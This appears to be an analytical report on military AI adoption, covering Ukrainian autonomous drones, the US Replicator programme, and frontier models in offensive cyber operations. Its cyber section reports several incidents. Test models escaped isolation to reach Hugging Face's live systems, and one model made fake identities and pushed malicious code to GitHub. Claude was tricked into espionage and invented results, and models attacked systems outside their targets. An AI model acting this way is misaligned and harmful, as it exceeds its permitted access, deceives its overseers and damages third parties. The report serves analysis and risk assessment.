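Simpler group control is spreading faster. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes software that plans routes for a whole group of drones and keeps them from colliding, while one operator switches between them and takes over each for the final minutes. One battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of using the software, but the ministry gives no starting number, and the battalion may have received more drones. The ministry overstates the benefit of flying without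 GPS when it says this keeps the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare, because an enemy can still attack the communications link the operator uses to control them.

The main benefit is that the drones need fewer people. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group has put five bomber drones under a single pilot because soldiers are scarce. Based on CSIS's description of a typical crew, five drones would need five pilots and three other people, so using one pilot cuts the total from eight to four. The total falls only by half because people still have to prepare the bombs and approve the attack.

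### Jamming, cables and decoys

Much of the development of AI guidance has been a response to jamming. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres. Early target recognition also worked at about 300 metres, so a drone could lock on only at the edge of the jammed zone, if at all. Extending the average recognition range in combat to a kilometre was a modest improvement in vision, but it made a large difference because the pilot could lock on well outside the zone and let the software fly the drone through it.

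Both armies also avoid radio jamming without AI, by flying a growing number of drones connected to the pilot by a fibre-optic cable. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact and can aim for a weak point, which terminal guidance does poorly. However, the drone has to carry the cable and can fly no further than its length. Some Ukrainian leaders at first resisted fibre-optic drones because they seemed low-tech, and Russia gained an early lead in them.

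Both sides use decoys such as inflatable tanks and plywood guns, which can fool the recognition software itself, and hide real equipment under heat-masking covers. Even simple concealment can work, as when US Marines evaded an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. CSIS says AI can see through some decoys that fool people, but it also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for target recognition. Both claims are plausible, because a model can learn to recognize last month's decoy from new footage and then fail on the next design.

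The contest between these drones and Ukraine's defences changes within weeks. By Ukraine's account, Russia began testing the autonomous Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones first shot some down in late June. On 3 July, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that the drones might evade conventional detectors. Detectors that rely on radio signals cannot find a drone that sends none. The fatal strike came three days later, so the defenders had a countermeasure within about two months, but not yet a reliable one.

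Captured drones make it faster to copy and counter an enemy's technology. CSIS found that an enemy can copy hardware within weeks, while encrypted software takes much longer. Russia didn't encrypt the Molniya drone's computer, so Ukraine was able to get a list of the targets the drone was looking for, which could help it design decoys. Export controls have been less of an obstacle than encryption. Nvidia doesn't sell the Jetson in Russia, but resellers do, and Ukrainian intelligence found one made in March 2025 inside a new Russian cruise missile.

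Skydio designed its X2 drone to American military requirements from the early 2010s, with fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming defeated it. The company's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement that resists jamming and flies without GPS.

### Large gains and an undecided war

Ukraine started with road-camera footage in 2022, ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, and had ordinary units using terminal guidance by late 2026. The first large purchase took about two years and general use about four and a half, which is extremely fast by the standards of the American programmes. Delta, a consumer drone industry and the chance to test in combat every day all helped.

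The importance of drones in this war is poor evidence that AI is important. The 10,000 AI-guided drones were half a percent of the roughly two million drones that Ukraine built in 2024. Human pilots had already made the front line deadly for vehicles and infantry before AI guidance was common. AI guidance has let the same number of drones and pilots hit more targets and keep attacking through jamming.

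Drones have not forced either side to give way in the war, which is in its fifth year. Azhnyuk told NPR that AI can make an army "10,000 times more effective", but nothing in the fighting suggests a gain near that size. Both sides have terminal guidance, so some of the gains cancel out. If Ukraine would otherwise have lost more ground to a bigger army, the guidance may have had a large effect that is hard to see, even though it has not settled the war.

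Ukraine's most spectacular drone attack, Operation Spiderweb, owed little to autonomous coordination. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 FPV drones from hiding places deep inside Russia against Russian strategic bomber bases. Militarnyi attributes the result to target selection, deception and logistics, which took 18 months to prepare. The drones did lasting damage to an expensive fleet, but Ukraine could not simply repeat the attack soon afterwards because Russia now knew the method.

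## The Replicator programme and the buying of autonomous drones

The United States, at peace, gave itself two years to buy thousands of autonomous systems through the Replicator programme, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Ukraine got AI-guided drones to ordinary units in about four and a half years while fighting for survival.

No public account describes the programme using a general-purpose model. Replicator's AI was specialised software for steering vehicles, coordinating them in groups and recognising objects. The case is mainly useful for understanding other parts of the gap, such as procurement, production and doctrine.

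### A promise of thousands

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. According to the Department of Defense, her goal was to field "attritable, autonomous systems at a scale of multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months. An attritable system is one cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it. Hicks wanted large numbers of them, in the air and at sea, to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. She also wanted the Pentagon to learn how to buy such systems faster, in a way it could repeat with other weapons.

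Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told Congress that October that the Pentagon's buying system could not meet such a timetable, except in very limited circumstances and outside the normal budgeting rules. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) includes his warning and reports that, to fund Replicator, the Pentagon asked to move $300 million from existing programmes, secured another $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025.

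Replicator had no budget line of its own, which Hicks presented as a way to avoid "new bureaucracy". The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, led the programme. DIU's former deputy head, Aditi Kumar, explained at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that Replicator could instead use money that some other programmes were not going to spend that year. Much of that money came from the armed services.

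The services therefore kept a good deal of control. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that the services insisted on using existing contracts instead of quicker ones, and that a committee of the military branches chose the aircraft. Some of the officers making these decisions may have lacked technical expertise. The committee chose the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles until its operator finds a target and then dives into it. One Pentagon office then managed the aircraft and another managed the munition, although the two are the same object.

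Kumar defended the decision to let the services lead, arguing that if DIU had done the buying itself, the services would have had no stake in the result and their culture would not have changed. If she is right, Hicks's two goals conflicted, because going around the services was the quickest way to get thousands of drones, but working through them was the best way to change how they buy. The arrangement was less rigid than Steckler's account suggests, since Replicator used a faster type of contract for drone boats and their software.

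### Hundreds by the deadline

A Switchblade 600 costs roughly $100,000, while most attritable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Money was tight but probably not the main cause of the shortfall. Buying 3,000 Switchblades would have cost $300 million, less than a third of the billion dollars the Pentagon sought, though the rest had to pay for boats, other aircraft and software.

Price matters much more at the scale of a real war. A billion dollars buys 10,000 Switchblades or a million drones at $1,000 each. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so 10,000 would last just over a day. The two kinds are not equivalent, because a war in the Pacific would require longer ranges than most Ukrainian drones have. Even so, a military that buys only the expensive kind will run out quickly.

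Production was a more direct limit. Kumar recalled that the manufacturer was making Switchblades "in the single digits" when Replicator chose them. According to Aviation Today (2025), the company announced in December 2024, only eight months before the deadline, that deliveries for Replicator had begun.

The figure of "hundreds" is often repeated, but the evidence for it is limited. T.S. Allen, who directed the first part of Replicator, told the Brookings audience in August 2025 that his team had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left, with thousands more on contract. He had left a couple of months earlier, so the total at the deadline may have been higher. The Congressional Research Service also attributes its figure to one former defence official. But The Washington Times (2025) interviewed a dozen people and concluded that the programme had probably fielded only hundreds. The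 Pentagon has not published a total, and its inspector general's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) is classified.

Hegseth had testified that June to "enormous strides towards delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems, as Responsible Statecraft reported. Allen called the result "sort of mission accomplished", and one Army brigade's experience gives that view some support. The brigade had no modern drones when its commander took over, but a year later it had Switchblades and two types of scouting drone. In exercises, the commander found them among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour telling Allen's office what still needed fixing.

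That brigade had a usable capability. Steckler reports that Replicator introduced no new doctrine or organisation, so units received drones without guidance on how to use them. The number of drones delivered does not show whether a unit has worked this out for itself.

### Where the AI failed

The clearest AI failures came when several machines had to work together. Asia Times, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that software failed to coordinate drones from different manufacturers and misidentified objects in tests. Kumar said she focused on hardware after Hicks promised thousands of systems, but the "real challenge" turned out to be software. She said the technical difficulty jumped at around 30 vehicles.

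Gathering the data also took longer than expected. Allen's team spent about six months, a quarter of the programme's two years, bringing test results and operational records together in a few places where developers could use them. He believed the Pentagon had more data than anyone else in the world, but it was scattered among organisations that each managed their own.

Accidents with the Navy's drone boats are harder to classify, because a boat with good AI can still crash if its engine doesn't receive the right command. In a test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled and another hit it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation published by Dawn, cites a person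 with direct knowledge who blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them.

Many other problems were unrelated to AI. One boat's rudder failed. Some suppliers had only prototypes when Replicator chose them, and wildfires in California may have disrupted production. A former official told The Washington Times that the Trump administration initially gave the programme very low priority because it came from the Biden administration. Another said that the services reduced their purchases during the change of government and that DIU had to make up the shortfall.

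The AI failures explain little of why the programme missed its target number of drones. A Switchblade counted as delivered whether or not it could cooperate with other drones, and even perfect coordination software would not have increased the factory's output. The failures matter more to the programme's purpose, because if each of thousands of drones needs its own trained operator, the military loses much of the benefit of buying autonomous ones.

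### Apaches and Shadows

The US Army had tried to combine drones with its existing forces long before Replicator. In Iraq in 2006, Task Force ODIN paired armed and unarmed drones with Apache attack helicopters. According to Steckler, Colonel A.T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, said the pairing raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. This is a commander's account of his own unit, but the drones did offer things that helicopters could not, such as constant observation from above and radio relay over long distances. The task force kept changing its equipment and assigned aircraft according to each mission's needs.

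In 2014 the Army began pairing Apaches with the RQ-7 Shadow, a surveillance drone, mainly to fill in for a scout helicopter that it was retiring. The Shadow was meant to watch the area for the helicopter pilots and mark targets for them, but it took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some of the wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army nevertheless continued the pairing until 2025, and was still publishing papers praising it in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme.

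It is unclear whether old habits or the aging drone caused the problem. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, concedes that the Shadow was becoming obsolete, and it might have worked poorly with an Apache under any doctrine. But a former Shadow operator told him that infantry units considered the same drone a "valued asset", while aviation units considered it "just a liability". The infantry used it for surveillance, which it did reasonably well, but the aviators wanted it to keep up with a helicopter.

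Senior officers also had a reason not to ask whether drones could replace some of the helicopters. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, warned that a drone fleet that grew too big would "start taking away from manned platforms".

Steckler's more worrying finding is that the Army named his squadron the top aviation battalion of 2021 partly for its commitment to a pairing that did not work. Headquarters has no reason to fix a new system if commanders use it reluctantly and report success, whereas refusing it would at least show that they don't want it. The same could easily happen with an AI planning tool that senior leaders have declared a priority.

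### Eight barriers

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight overlapping groups. The table gives an example of each, mostly from the Replicator and Apache programmes. The last column is a judgement about whether better AI would have helped.

| Barrier | Example | Would better AI have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Software struggled to coordinate different makers' drones | Yes |
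| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as assistants to helicopter pilots | No |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices managed the Switchblade | No |
| Political obstacles | A new administration reportedly gave Replicator low priority | No |
| Industrial challenges | Factories were slow and needed foreign parts | Hardly |
| Testing and evaluation | Limited early tests left the Switchblade unprepared for jamming | Partly |
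| Integration | Apache crews were too busy to manage a drone as well | Partly |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Partly |

One unsolved technical problem can stop a programme by itself, so counting the rows would be misleading. When AI progress removes one cause of delay, the remaining problems still hold the programme up. Even if an AI could have flown the Shadow without distracting the Apache crew, the aircraft still couldn't have launched in time.

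### Two theories of delay

The adoption-capacity theory of Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, predicts this sort of delay. According to the theory, how fast a military adopts a technology depends on what it costs and how much the organisation has to change to use it. A military with enough money can buy the technology, but spending more does little to make a branch built around pilots accept that it needs fewer of them. The theory implies that small drones should spread quickly to armies with little money and slowly through a rich military with established ways of fighting.

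The Apache programme fits the theory well. The Army spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the pairing and got little from it because it would not reorganise. Replicator also fits, but its cost and organisation were not separate factors. A committee from the existing branches contributed to the cost by picking a drone 100 times as expensive as a typical Ukrainian one.

Battlefield need, as well as adoption capacity, helps explain Ukraine's speed. Ukrainian leaders, too, resisted early FPV drones, but changed their minds because troops at the front needed the drones to avoid losing more territory. The United States has had no comparable pressure.

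Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who study the politics of technology, argue that general-purpose technologies (those with uses throughout an economy) change armed forces broadly but late, largely through indirect gains in productivity. They also argue that such technologies favour countries with a strong civilian industry in them. Their main example is electricity. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about half of the mechanical power in American factories by 1920. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work.

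The Army used the Shadow drone much as factories first used electricity, when they replaced the steam engine with one big motor. In both cases, a new machine went into an old layout and brought a small benefit. If Ding and Dafoe are right, giving every headquarters a chatbot will also achieve less than redesigning the headquarters. Hegseth's strategy requires that redesign, and the equivalent change in factories took decades.

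However, a two-year programme can do little to confirm a theory about change over decades, because almost any delay is consistent with the theory. Ukraine's rapid adoption of terminal guidance may not be a counterexample, because one useful application can arrive long before a general transformation. The theory's claim about civilian industry is easier to check now.

### Chinese parts

Steckler reports that Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the American commercial market and more than 80 percent of the world market. The United States also relies on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. American rules limit Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer said that these limits made building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". The company has an obvious interest in looser rules, but many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese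 motors, batteries or controllers, so these parts must be difficult to avoid.

Labour costs add to the difference. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, while a comparable American earns more than $5,000. The AI boom can also make engines harder to obtain. Blue Water Autonomy, which builds unmanned ships, competes for them with data centre builders, who use the same engines in their generators.

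Kumar said that Replicator's targets were too small to strain these supply chains, but that an order for hundreds of thousands of drones would strain them. Replicator therefore fell short even though it demanded less of industry than a long war would. This supports Ding and Dafoe's claim about civilian industry, but it complicates any forecast about AI, because the United States leads in frontier models and advanced chips but is weak in the batteries and motors that drones also need. Its main supplier of those parts is China, a potential wartime enemy.

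Civilian industry will help in other ways. Allen said in 2025 that a chip able to pick out a weak point on a tank would add about $1,000 to the cost of a $1,000 drone. He expected the price to fall fast enough to make such drones available within two years, without the Pentagon having to pay for most of the progress.

### The reforms since Replicator

The Pentagon has since abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, its slow process for agreeing on what the forces needed before buying it. The Washington Times reported that three decision forums would replace the system, with a pool of money for promising products. The Pentagon also replaced its programme offices with portfolio acquisition executives, each responsible for an entire category of equipment. One executive could have managed the whole Switchblade, so this reform removes one cause of Replicator's trouble.

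Central control does not guarantee speed, though. A single office has run the F-35 fighter programme since 2001, and the programme has had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth. Steckler also warns that the old requirements process, despite its faults, told companies what to build. Without minimum standards, the services could buy drones that cannot work together, which was one of Replicator's main problems.

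In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator from DIU to a group under Special Operations Command. The largest reform, an Autonomous Warfare Command for the whole military, is still a plan. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. It is to have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Hegseth said it would "fuse procurement with operations", letting troops and engineers improve equipment together, and announced new career specialities for people who work with autonomous systems. Each service will also set up a component command, as Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

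*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable set out in a memo of 30 November. The planning team, called Project Agincourt, is to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and propose a commander by 7 January 2027. The command is to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

The command could fix two of the causes. Permanent careers and a headquarters devoted to autonomy would give someone the job of writing the doctrine that Replicator lacked. Its own buying powers could free it from the services' contracts and committees. But a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo, but a later secretary could take those back. Even if the command opens on time, it will have less than 16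 months before the next president takes office and could give it lower priority, as reportedly happened to Replicator in 2025.

The new command could also repeat a mistake made with DIU. A defence industry source told The Washington Times that DIU struggled because the Pentagon had built "another entity on the side" of institutions that already had their own rules. Like DIU, the new command will have to work with every service. Navy officials told GAO that even within their own service, work on autonomous systems was causing confusion because responsibilities had not been formally assigned. A single powerful commander might settle such disputes or become another party to them.

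Reorganising doesn't produce batteries or make coordination software work, and buying earlier doesn't necessarily help. In a 2026 review, GAO found that nine weapons programmes had entered a fast-track process since 2018 with several immature technologies and had made limited progress in maturing them.

### Faster purchases

Defenders of the reforms can point to recent successes such as the LUCAS attack drone. SpektreWorks, which has perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for it in summer 2025. Steckler reports that LUCAS was flying in combat in the war with Iran less than a year later. That is far quicker than the Switchblade's path through Replicator, and much cheaper.

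The choice of starting date makes the LUCAS timeline look a little shorter than it was. SpektreWorks copied the Iranian Shahed, a design already proven in combat, and the contract came through a programme set up in 2022. Kumar said that work on what appears to be the same project began while she was at DIU. LUCAS also does a job that militaries already give to missiles, so it requires little reorganisation. Under Horowitz's theory, such a weapon should spread quickly.

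The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme offers more than $1 billion in contracts to companies that compete in trials. A Ukrainian firm, SkyFall, and its British partner won the first phase with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the next entry. Their drone, which a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable, won on qualities such as ease of use and speed of production. The result is good evidence that the Pentagon has become better at finding cheap, practical drones, but little evidence that the Pentagon can field autonomous ones faster.

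The Army's SkyFoundry project aims to make or buy millions of drones within two or three years, but it is unclear how many a company as small as SpektreWorks could supply. Steckler thinks the Army may end up with many cheap drones that people fly and far fewer large autonomous ones.

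## Frontier models in offensive cyber operations

In an offensive cyber operation, a military breaks into an enemy's computers to steal, alter or destroy data. Such operations are the strongest case for the view that a frontier model is already a military capability. Replicator had to wait for factories and depended on foreign batteries and motors. A cyber operation needs none of these because its weapon is software, which frontier models write very well. An operator can copy the weapon for nothing and send it to another continent in about a second.

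The model needs computing power, which can run short. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to its Claude Mythos model, partly because officials thought Anthropic had too little computing capacity. But the model runs on the same kind of computers that serve ordinary customers, so a military doesn't have to design or build new ones.

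### What models can do in a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and measures how far a model gets without human help. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack, for about £65 an attempt, but that none could finish it (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step AISI range that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

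*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that an updated version of Mythos then doubled its success rate on that range and became the first model to pass Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute published results for its hardest range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Its builders gave this range stronger security and planted no way in, so the models had to find routes that nobody had designed.

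| Range | What it simulates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Updated Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 runs |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Updated Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | A better-defended company network | GPT-5.6 Sol: no runs. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every completed run |

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. One of Replicator's Switchblade drones costs about as much as 2,000 such runs.

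AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking by the public versions. That matters for judging the danger from ordinary users, but a military would want the safeguards off too. The absence of a security team matters more, because real defenders can notice an intruder and remove it. A mistake in the setup also gave the model a head start. All 12 runs were against one network, so they show that the model can solve the same problem reliably, but not whether it can solve others.

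*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found more uneven abilities. The model scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but 52 percent on evading detection, compared with 51 percent for the previous model. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

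### Break-ins outside the laboratory

Models being tested also reached real systems in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company thought was an isolated environment, had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Meta reported a similar incident in August. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code to GitHub, a public site for sharing software, during an AISI evaluation in July. Anthropic judged the behaviour severe.

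These incidents partly address the complaint that cyber ranges are artificial, because Hugging Face is a working company with real users. But none of the victims was a military network expecting an attack from a foreign state. The models also reached systems that their operators had not meant them to touch, which a commander would count as a failure. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who ran the OpenAI test for not isolating it adequately, and reject the idea that the models had "gone rogue".

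The best evidence of deliberate use by a state comes from September 2025, when Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. The group deceived the model by presenting the work as a test of defences. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points. If the upper figure is right, people did a tenth of the work, and the same staff could run about ten times as many operations.

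However, the campaign got into only a few of its targets. Claude also overstated its findings and invented some results, so the spies had to check its work. It was a usable but modest capability for espionage. The models available in December 2026 are much better at hacking, though nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much better such a campaign would go now.

### Claude Mythos at the NSA

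Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company thought the model's hacking ability made it too dangerous for general release, so it gave access to about 40 organisations, mostly through Project Glasswing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks into foreign networks for the United States, was using the model by 19 April, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had blacklisted Anthropic less than two months earlier. It was unclear what the NSA was using the model for, but other organisations with access were mainly looking for weaknesses in their own systems.

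By early June, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to adapt the company's Mythos model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarises the Financial Times article that first reported this, and adds that the NSA was using Mythos offensively and could use it against networks in China or Iran. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) covers the same article but describes offensive use as unconfirmed. Whether or not the NSA was using Mythos offensively, the engineers' presence suggests that the model was not a finished weapon.

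The NSA then lost some of its access because of another US government department. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models and required a licence before any foreign person could use them. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, the newer version, according to two unnamed people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The agency may have kept earlier versions. GovConWire reported that the Commerce Department later let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, without specifying how many or how it chose them.

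Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses. Such an exercise is still serious evidence about the model, but authorised testers may start with knowledge and access that an enemy would have to obtain, and nobody has published the exercise's conditions.

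The NSA was reportedly using Mythos less than three weeks after the model was announced, while the Pentagon took 203 days to put ChatGPT on its office portal. As with Maven, this speed depended on long preparation. The NSA could add Mythos to the hackers, targets, secret networks and legal powers it already had. A country without such an agency would get much less from the same model.

### Cyber Command and the Army

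Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations, got its first dedicated AI funding in 2026. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* that the command was testing commercial AI and building infrastructure that would let operators swap one model for another, even a Chinese one. The command asked for $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" programme in 2026 and $138 million for 2027, according to Developments Today's *Cyber Command wants AI to move from pilot effort to operational layer*. The larger figure is only 6 percent of the $2.3 billion request for Maven and its companion system.

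Army Cyber Command has been more open about its defensive agents than its offensive ones. In April it set up Task Force Lexington, which trains agents for particular jobs, such as network analyst. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes the process:

1. The task force builds an agent for one role and trains it.
2. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no harm.
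3. Human operators check its work and retrain it.
4. The agent moves onto the Army's own network with tight limits on what it may do.
5. The task force loosens those limits step by step as the agent improves.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that none of the agents had strayed. In August, he told an audience in Georgia that people still made every decision about risk, DefenseScoop reported. This resembles how an army trains a new soldier, and it takes time however good the underlying model is.

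The offensive programme is called ECHOTRIBBLE. Biddle (2026) obtained documents that the command had sent to possible contractors and reported on them in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. They describe agents that would move through an enemy's systems on their own, identify targets and "neutralize" them, which could mean temporarily disabling or deleting them. The programme is at an early stage, and the documents are evidence only of what the Army wants.

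| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command is testing commercial AI | Its chief AI officer, on the record | Confirmed |
| AI agents work on the Army's own network | The head of Army Cyber Command, on the record | Confirmed |
| The Army wants autonomous offensive agents | Documents sent to contractors | Documented plan |
| Mythos attacked American classified systems in a test | A named senator, corrected by an unnamed official | Likely, details disputed |
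| Anthropic engineers worked at the NSA | Unnamed sources | Reported |
| The NSA used Mythos against foreign networks | Unnamed sources | Reported, unconfirmed |

All confirmed uses of frontier models in cyber operations have been for testing or defence. This is weak evidence that offensive use is rare, because an agency that had broken into a Chinese network would not announce it. But claims that the models have already changed offensive operations rely on anonymous reports.

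### The work that surrounds a break-in

In *No Shortcuts* (2022), the political scientist Max Smeets asked why states struggle to build a military cyber force even after founding a cyber command. He argued that a force needs people, exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), tools, infrastructure and an organisation that can make them work together. He considered people the most important element, including analysts, linguists, testers, administrators and lawyers as well as hackers. He also argued that outsiders tend to overrate the importance of a stock of secret flaws.

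Capable agents remove much of the shortage of exploits and tools. They also reduce the shortage of hackers, which used to be among the hardest to fix because good hackers take years to train. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, told Congress in April that AI would automate lower-risk tasks and free people for the most specialised ones (Sutton (2026)). By December, her prediction looked a little conservative, because the models were doing well at tasks that had needed specialists.

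Agents help less with choosing a target. On a cyber range the goal is set in advance, but in a war somebody has to work out which of several thousand computers supports an enemy's air defences, what would happen if it failed, and whether the enemy has a backup. Part of the answer is in documents that an agent could steal and sort, as Claude did for the Chinese group. The rest may depend on spies, satellites or an officer who knows how the enemy's headquarters reacts when its systems fail.

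AISI's ranges start with the attacker already holding a foothold in the network, so they don't test the ability to get in. Military networks are often cut off from the internet, and an intelligence service may spend months finding a supplier or another person who can provide a way into one. A faster model cannot make an engineer plug a laptop into such a network, though it shortens the work once the attacker has access.

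Infrastructure includes the servers an attacker uses to hide its identity and the places where it rehearses. The United States and Israel reportedly tested Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, on centrifuges of the same type. Operations that only affect data need little new hardware, but one meant to break a particular machine may need a copy of it, which can be as hard to obtain as anything bought through Replicator.

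Getting legal authority also takes time. American law requires different approvals for stealing information and for destroying an enemy's equipment, even when the same access makes both possible. Novotny said that existing military rules cover hospitals, schools and other civilian targets, so AI does not need rules of its own. He may be right in principle, but a lawyer who reviews one carefully planned operation a month would have to work very differently if agents proposed 50 a day.

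### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer's article "The Subversive Trilemma" (2021) explains why cyber operations often achieve less than planned. The attacker secretly turns a victim's own systems against it, and wants speed, intensity (the size of the effect) and control over what happens. Maschmeyer argues that gaining one usually means losing some of the others. An attacker who hurries has less time to learn the system, and one who seeks a large effect is more likely to be discovered or to hit the wrong thing.

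His main evidence is Russia's campaign against Ukraine. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The operation took months to prepare, but engineers restored the electricity within about six hours. The NotPetya attack in 2017 did far more damage, about $10 billion by an American government estimate, but it spread around the world and hit Russian companies too.

Agents clearly improve speed. They may also allow a larger effect for the same preparation time, because 100 agents can study 100 parts of a system at once. The trade-off would still exist, but the attacker would get more of everything for the same effort. This seems more likely than agents leaving the trilemma unchanged, since much of the slowness Maschmeyer describes came from the time skilled labour took.

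Some of the slowness, though, came from attackers trying to stay hidden, and evasion was the ability that hardly improved between the two OpenAI models. Irregular's 52 percent evasion score is an average over test problems, not a real chance of escape. But as an illustration, an operation with a 52 percent chance of escaping notice on each of five separate occasions would succeed about 4 percent of the time (0.52⁵). That is why a model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at hiding may suit a single sudden attack better than a year of quiet spying. The National Cyber Security Centre said in March that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

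The evidence on control is worse. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous", because models had knowingly attacked systems that were not their targets. The incidents of July 2026 support his warning. The models involved had loose instructions and poor containment. A military would write stricter instructions, but it could not sandbox an agent operating on the open internet or inside an enemy's network.

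Novotny responds that Cyber Command would never release a tool with no human oversight. Oversight limits the damage but slows the operation. If an agent needs five hours to get through a network and an officer has to approve four steps, each after an hour's wait, the operation takes nine hours. That delay is tolerable for most purposes and becomes a serious handicap only against a defender whose own agents respond in minutes, which is what officials expect.

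### Whether a cyber operation can decide a war

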